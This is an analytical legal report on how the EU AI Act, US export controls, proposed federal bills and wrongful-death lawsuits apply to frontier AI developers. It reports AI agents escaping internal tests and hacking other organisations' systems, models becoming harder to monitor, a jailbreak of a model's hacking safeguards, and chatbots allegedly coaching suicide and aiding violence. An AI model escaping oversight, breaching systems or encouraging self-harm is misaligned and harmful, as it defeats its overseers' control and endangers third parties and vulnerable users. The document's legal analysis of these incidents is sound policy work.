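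In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on offering the model in the EU, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the evidence must appear to show a breach. This is probably the power most relevant to catastrophic risk, but it may be legally vulnerable. The Commission created it in a procedural regulation, and a company could argue that the act authorised the Commission only to settle the details of evaluations and fines. Nobody has yet tested that argument in court.

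All these remedies are limited geographically. If the Commission bans a model from the European market, the developer can still run it in California. The ban costs the developer money, but the danger remains if the model can act over the internet or help someone elsewhere build a weapon.

### What the AI Office has done so far

In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. So by number of companies, most of this early work concerned copyright and transparency.

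The office then turned to incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the first of these before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On November 6, the Commission sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

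As of December 4, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against either company. It planned to open them that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It has announced no fines or recalls under these rules. But four months is a short time for a regulator, and the office has moved faster against frontier developers than California has under SB 53.

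Incident reporting has worked less well. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes code. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. A reporting deadline can't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident, and she said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

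The law is also unclear about which incidents a company must report. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company may therefore not have to report an agent that escapes but does no harm. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that similar incidents in future may not qualify. California's legislature deliberately chose a similar limit. The European Commission could soften the EU's limit through guidance, and it has already told companies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

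### Does the act cover a model still in testing?

The planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on an exemption for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The agents escaped during tests, so a company could argue that the act didn't yet apply to them. Four members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiator on the act, Brando Benifei, have warned that the rules do not cover the testing phase, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

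The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026) that the duties run from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to assess risks that stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" would have little effect if the duty began only at release. Providers must also notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends.

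This argument is stronger for a model that the company later sells in the EU than for one it never releases, because the act focuses on products and a company becomes a provider by putting one on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to unreleased models.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could also argue that a test lost its protection when the agent reached another company's servers. But this reading is strained, because the act seems to refer to deliberate trials. A safer approach, which Bloomberg's sources mention, would be to treat the escapes as evidence that the companies had assessed risk badly during internal research. The Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risk applied at that stage.

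If the Commission loses, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments without being covered by the act, as long as it kept the model in-house. SB 53 is clearer on this point because it requires reports on internal use.

### Does EU law change what foreign developers do?

EU law can affect foreign developers because they want access to a rich market of about 450 million people. Once a company has changed its methods for Europe, using the new methods everywhere may be cheaper than maintaining two systems. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. It should be strongest for features that a company can't easily vary by region. A developer trains a model once, so a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon gives the same result for customers in Paris and Texas, and protecting the model's weights from theft protects people in both places.

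Companies can divide other kinds of compliance by country. After Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation, though its main dispute at the time was over data protection, not the AI Act. European law can therefore alter or delay a release, but neither case made a model safer elsewhere.

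There seems to be no public example of a frontier developer delaying a release worldwide, or training a model differently, because of the systemic-risk rules. The best evidence of the rules' influence is that leading American companies signed the code's safety chapter, now answer the AI Office's questions, and have reported at least some incidents to it. A Commission spokesman said the rules had already forced companies to hand over information, but declined to give details.

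The escapes happened after OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code and while the duties already applied, which is evidence against the rules having a strong effect. However, the incidents the two companies disclosed in July came before the Commission could fine anyone, so they are a poor test of enforcement.

The US government also limits what the EU can do. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. After the EU fined Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission may therefore hesitate to order a recall even when it has the legal power to do so.

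The effect on Chinese developers is probably weaker. The act applies to them too, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) names DeepSeek among the companies that the AI Office will monitor. But no Chinese developer was on the first list of companies that signed the code, in August 2025. DeepSeek also publishes its weights. The Commission could order European companies to stop offering such a model, but it couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. Fines are also harder to collect from a company with few assets or sales in Europe.

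### Where lawyers can make a difference

Lawyers helped to create many of these rules after the legislature had passed the act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties. The Commission also consulted on its rules for evaluations and fines. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked in its April submission for stronger rights of defence and better protection for models during evaluations. Lawyers concerned about AI safety can answer the same consultations, and a good paragraph in a response could have more influence than an article about what the act should have said.

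Many of the act's most important terms are still open to interpretation. Officials have to decide what makes an incident serious, when development falls under the act and which alternatives to the code are adequate. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has a team on EU law and lists a forthcoming commentary on the general-purpose rules among its publications. Such commentaries can be influential while there are no court judgments to cite. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, which is a reason to do this work now.

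The regulator, the AI Office, is short of staff. In July 2026 it had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Christoph. Companies, by contrast, can hire as many outside lawyers as they like. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, already offers lessons from those requests.

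Another lawyer in the office could therefore be unusually valuable, especially one who can use technical evidence to write decisions that courts will uphold. The Commission generally hires only EU citizens, so many American and British lawyers would have to contribute from outside.

Private lawyers have fewer ways to get involved. The office's public complaint tool doesn't cover breaches of the model rules (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). But a business that builds on someone else's model can file a formal complaint against the developer, and employees and contractors can report violations anonymously. A lawyer for a small software company that builds on a frontier model could therefore complain to the Commission about the developer's safety practices, but a member of the public harmed by the model could not use the same procedure.

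## The June 2026 order that withdrew two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models within hours, although no federal statute expressly lets an agency take a dangerous model off the market. The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, but no one enforcing that Act or SB 53 has yet taken such drastic action against a frontier developer.

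### From the letter to the settlement

The models were Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected customers. Both were very good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic had added safeguards to Fable to stop people from using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned about it.

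At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

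The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). David Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed with Anthropic in an open letter. If they are right, the shutdown prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. The government has not published evidence that would settle the question.

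On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos remained limited to approved American organizations.

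Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners vetted by the government. It had not planned any restriction but added one at the White House's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI said that this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

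### When does using a model count as an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. A transfer within the United States can also count as an export. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export".

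A model's weights fit these rules fairly well, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration added weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule. In any case, Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send a prompt over the internet, and Anthropic's servers return an answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange is probably not an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed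 a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to do so.

The mere possibility of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of prompts, seems too weak a basis for the order. Commerce could argue that access gives away some of the technology this way, but the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

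Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some of the model's answers are themselves technology. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as information necessary to use a controlled hacking tool. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but not stopping a Canadian from using Fable to improve a cover letter. To defend a total ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which is the fact in dispute.

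### How a private letter can bind one company

A federal agency imposing new duties usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments, which takes months. BIS can instead send an "is informed" letter telling one company that it needs a license for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once and isn't published. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No earlier letter had covered every foreign person in the world.

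One of the two powers Commerce relied on is a regulation that allows these letters when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)), but it hardly explains a ban on customers in Canada or France.

The other power, in the 2018 act, permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The act applies those controls to technologies that several agencies have identified together, through a process that includes public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the Anthropic order had no interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026), but a court could well decide that review was required.

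### Could a court have stopped the order?

Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that the judge had nothing left to decide. No ruling on the merits appears to have been publicly reported.

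Legion's suit would have been hard to win even if the order had stayed in force. People who challenge a federal agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from that kind of review, so Commerce may never have to convince a judge that its order was sensible. A company can still argue that Commerce acted wholly outside its statute, but the Supreme Court stressed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed.

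Constitutional claims remain available. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether the amendment protects a model. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing of weights without waiting for the courts to decide. When the government licenses speech, those protections typically include clear standards, a prompt decision and quick access to a judge.

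### The voluntary framework and the White House Accord

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a much less strict system. National security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They were then to design a framework in which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review (Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). A developer could then give the government early access for up to 30 days. An earlier draft had allowed 90, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

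The executive order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. An article in Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed one through the order, since he invoked no statute that would support it. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

In September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It is also voluntary and consists largely of measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire the external auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Auditors could examine models that a company uses only in-house,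 which early access before release might miss. But they have no power to stop anything, and the companies choose and pay them.

### Does this amount to licensing?

In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Because the administration hasn't published the framework, outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether participating developers may still share their models with other governments.

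In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that no single step created a license, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. A developer can legally refuse to take part, but it knows that Commerce could send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. The best evidence for this view is that OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 for twelve days while it waited for an approval that no statute required.

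Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but his main fear is abuse. A president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or delay a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Without a published standard, it is hard to tell whether such an order is motivated by safety or by a grudge.

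The system gives developers fewer procedural protections than true licensing would. A drug company can apply for approval, learn why the regulator refused and appeal, but Anthropic had no such procedure. The system is also weaker than true licensing, because a developer willing to challenge it might show that Commerce never had the power to impose it.

For catastrophic risk, the larger problem is that export controls apply only when a model reaches a foreign person, so they don't stop a team of Americans from running a dangerous model in-house. Thirteen days after the administration cleared GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed that one version of it, together with an unreleased model, had carried out the Hugging Face break-in during an internal test. Controlling the public release could not have prevented that. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026)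 points out that export controls also can't recall weights that a developer has already published.

### Due process and the case for acting fast

Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis for at least part of what it covered, but he calls the letter "standardless". Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, reports that Rozenshtein later described export controls as a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems in an article in The Hill. Due process is the constitutional requirement that the government act fairly, usually by giving notice and a hearing, before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Anthropic says it received no written details of the security concern and only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

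The settlement was also private, so the next developer can't learn from it what would trigger an order or satisfy the government. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that companies that expect disclosure to lead to a recall may cooperate less and disclose fewer vulnerabilities, which would make models more dangerous.

There is a good case for speed, however. If a jailbreak really does let people use a model as a cyber weapon, they can do so the day they hear of it, and a rule that takes six months would come too late. A detailed public explanation might also teach attackers the technique or reveal what American intelligence agencies know. The Atlantic Council notes that an anonymous White House official defended the order to Politico as a last resort, saying the administration had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic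 to cooperate. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that a legitimate cybersecurity concern may lie behind the order, but says it may have been misguided or disproportionate.

Courts have dealt with similar conflicts before. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize rotting poultry without a hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up its wind farms on security grounds, and a federal appeals court held that the company should have been able to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. An emergency can therefore justify delaying a hearing, and the government can withhold classified evidence.

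Anthropic's claim would be harder to win than Ralls's, because courts have traditionally said that nobody has a right to trade abroad. But this order also cut off American customers in practice. If the letter had expired after 14 days unless Commerce gave its reasons to a judge, it would have worked just as quickly on June 12.

### Three bills that would replace the letter

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

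| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Binding safety standards, and testing before internal or external use |
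| Form in early December 2026 | Revision of a bill from earlier in the year | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would do the most to formalize the administration's current practice, since it would turn informal approval into a legal requirement. The SAFE AI Act would probably reduce catastrophic risk the most. It covers models that a company uses only in-house. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

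The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government could halt a model without the new testing system to help determine whether a halt was justified. The due-process objection would therefore apply to the Act too, unless its emergency section set its own standards and provided a way to challenge orders in court.

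The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, but it might not cover a similar one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others.

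None of these bills is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would have to win over about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far. But Anthropic has said since the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process, so the industry won't be united against the idea.

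### What lawyers could have changed

A government lawyer could have greatly improved the June 12 letter with a few hours of editing. Rozenshtein notes that barring Anthropic's foreign staff might have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce exempted those employees from the Mythos controls two weeks later, and could have done so in the first letter. It could also have named the dangerous uses, limited the order to the countries it was worried about, and said what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted.

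After the emergency, BIS could publish a control for the whole industry. Mayer Brown points to BIS's holding category for new technologies, where the agency could specify the technical features that make a model a concern. Every developer would then know the threshold in advance. A later administration could easily undo such a measure, which is why the Atlantic Council prefers a statute.

Lawyers outside government had less influence in June. Anthropic could have asked a court for an emergency order, but it complied and negotiated, and Fable was available again in 19 days, perhaps sooner than a lawsuit would have managed. Its lawyers could have prepared a way to keep serving verified American customers if the government barred foreign ones. That would have protected the business but done little for safety.

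Lawfare and Just Security had analyzed the order within days, and Mayer Brown was advising clients on it before the month ended, but most of this legal commentary came after the decision. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, observes that the government still has no standard process for evaluating a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Officials in a hurry use whatever tool already exists, so a lawyer who drafts a narrower legal tool before the next emergency could have much more influence than one who criticizes the order afterwards.

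The SAFE AI Act is the obvious place for rules on emergency orders, since its sponsors are still working from a discussion draft. The bill would need to specify how much evidence an order requires, how soon it expires and which court can review classified material.

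## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to ChatGPT

The Californian, European and federal measures described so far all depend on officials, but bereaved families can sue AI developers directly. Since 2024, dozens of private plaintiffs have sued over suicides, mental breakdowns and shootings that they link to chatbots. No court appears to have found a developer liable for a death yet, so most public knowledge of the chatbot conversations comes from the plaintiffs' allegations.

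### From one family's suit to a mass tort

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot platform Character.AI, in 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after forming an intense emotional bond with one of the platform's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let her main claims go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, so no court has determined what caused Setzer's death.

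Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. That November, lawyers asked the California courts to handle *Raine* together with seven similar cases. Five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against deliberately aiding a suicide, a violation that would also be evidence of negligence.

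The court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026. One judge now manages the legal questions the cases share and the exchange of evidence, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own injury. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) compares the proceeding to the mass litigation over tobacco, asbestos and opioids. The proceeding is still growing, and the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) and its co-counsel filed several more suits in October.

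Other plaintiffs are victims of ChatGPT users, or their families. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. One of them was Tiru Chabba, whose widow alleges that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, sent ChatGPT thousands of messages, and that it explained how to operate his weapons and when the campus would be busiest. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged violence (Gold (2026), in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). Seven families sued over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's account internally but had not alerted the authorities, and chief executive Sam Altman has apologised.

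| Litigation | Main claims | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Negligence, product liability, deceptive trade practices | Settled, with no ruling on the merits |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unfair competition | Part of the coordinated proceeding, with no finding of liability |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431 | Product liability and negligence, with aiding suicide in some cases | Under one judge since February 2026 |
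| Florida State University suits | Wrongful death, gross negligence, product liability, failure to warn | OpenAI's request to dismiss the amended suits awaits a ruling |
| Florida attorney general's suit | Unfair and deceptive practices, public nuisance, breach of duty of care | In state court, with a request for a temporary injunction |
| Eight more attorneys general's suits | Deception about safety, misuse of children's data, public nuisance | Filed on October 14, 2026 |

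### What the Raines have to prove

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents allege that he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts for months, and that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had considered suicide for years before he used it, and that he broke the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

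To win in negligence, the Raines have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

California law presumes that everyone owes others a duty of reasonable care. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's supreme court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that it has no more duty than a pastor. The Raines have a good answer, because they allege that ChatGPT made their son's condition worse, not just that it failed to rescue him.

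To prove breach, the Raines must also show that a reasonable company would have acted differently, for instance by ending conversations about self-harm or alerting a parent. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week to launch before Google.

A later suit makes a sharper argument about breach. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died after allegedly following a ChatGPT schedule for stopping her medication. Her parents point out that under OpenAI's published rules, users could not override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text but could override the guidance on medical advice (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). OpenAI will struggle to argue that it couldn't have made the medical rule equally firm, though it can still argue that doing so would have denied helpful answers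 to many people.

**Causation** is probably the hardest element to prove. The Raines must show that OpenAI's carelessness was a substantial factor in Adam's death, which normally means that he would have lived without it. The chat logs are unusually detailed evidence of his state of mind, but they can't show what he would have done without ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Some of them would die whatever a chatbot wrote, so the fact that someone talked to ChatGPT before a suicide is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. The Raines' case depends on what ChatGPT wrote to their son and how he responded.

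A death clearly counts as damage. The Raines can claim for the loss of their son, and his estate can seek punitive damages if OpenAI knowingly disregarded the danger. Plaintiffs who survived a psychosis may find damage harder to establish in some states. Mondaq cites a New York case in which a federal court dismissed gambling addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because product liability there requires physical injury.

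### Is a chatbot a product?

If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines can win without proving carelessness. Under California's product liability rules, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits.

Commentators disagree about whether *Garcia* decided that the chatbot is a product. National Law Review reports that the court found it to be one, while Mondaq describes the question as still open. The judge treated the app as a product only for complaints about its design, not about the ideas it expressed, and she was ruling only on the pleadings. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California proceeding. Field (2026) reported in Law360 that the company has also told the Florida court that ChatGPT can't be a product, much less a defective one.

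The best precedent for OpenAI may be *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia and ate a poisonous species, and a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI therefore focus on features that a book lacks, such as memory, flattery and a tendency to keep every conversation going. That approach suits *Raine* better than the Florida shooting case, where much of the alleged help consisted of facts about guns and crowds. If courts refuse to apply product liability to ChatGPT's output, the plaintiffs would lose their strict liability claims but could still argue negligence.

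### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words because users have a right to receive them. The judge in *Garcia* let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

Social media cases suggest how plaintiffs could win even if a chatbot's output is speech. On June 9, 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child, reasoning that the liability came from the platforms' design features, not their content (Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction is harder to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot flatters its user through the words it produces, whereas endless scrolling is separate from the videos on a platform.

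But the First Amendment doesn't protect all speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has conceded nothing similar, so Chabba's widow will need another argument against the free-speech defence. She has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

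Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a weaker defence. This 1996 statute stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects Facebook when a user posts a libel, but ChatGPT writes its own answers. National Law Review considers the defence highly unlikely to succeed. It might still help a developer whose chatbot only quoted another website.

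### When the user commits the final act

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court made an exception for cases where a defendant's negligence causes an impulse the victim can't control. If the victim understood the act and could have refrained, the negligent defendant isn't liable.

That rule could defeat some sympathetic plaintiffs. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that ChatGPT led him over three months from Stoic philosophy to the belief that death was freedom. They say the police identified these discussions as a contributing factor in his death (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Even if the police reached that conclusion, gradual persuasion differs from an uncontrollable impulse. But a court could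 reasonably hold that a child's choice deserves less weight than an adult's, or that the old rule doesn't suit a chatbot that a suicidal person uses every night.

A deliberate crime by someone else also usually breaks the chain of causation, unless the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives its guests broken locks can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Chabba's widow answers that anyone reading all the conversations together would have seen an imminent plan to hurt people (EIN Presswire, 2026, *LAWSUIT*). OpenAI again asked for dismissal in November, after the plaintiffs amended their suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

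The Tumbler Ridge families have a stronger argument that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm, because its staff had noticed the shooter's account. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's supreme court required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients threaten. If courts extended this duty to AI developers only when their staff knew of a threat, companies would have a reason to monitor less. A duty to look for obvious threats would avoid that problem but would reduce users' privacy.

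Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his paranoia. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed his estate's suit to proceed alongside a state suit on behalf of his mother's estate, because encouraging self-harm and encouraging harm to others are different issues (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The ruling was procedural, and neither estate has proved its allegations.

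### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which classifies software as a product, removes much of this uncertainty. It covers software used over the internet and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a chatbot user who suffered a psychosis wouldn't need a physical injury to bring a claim.

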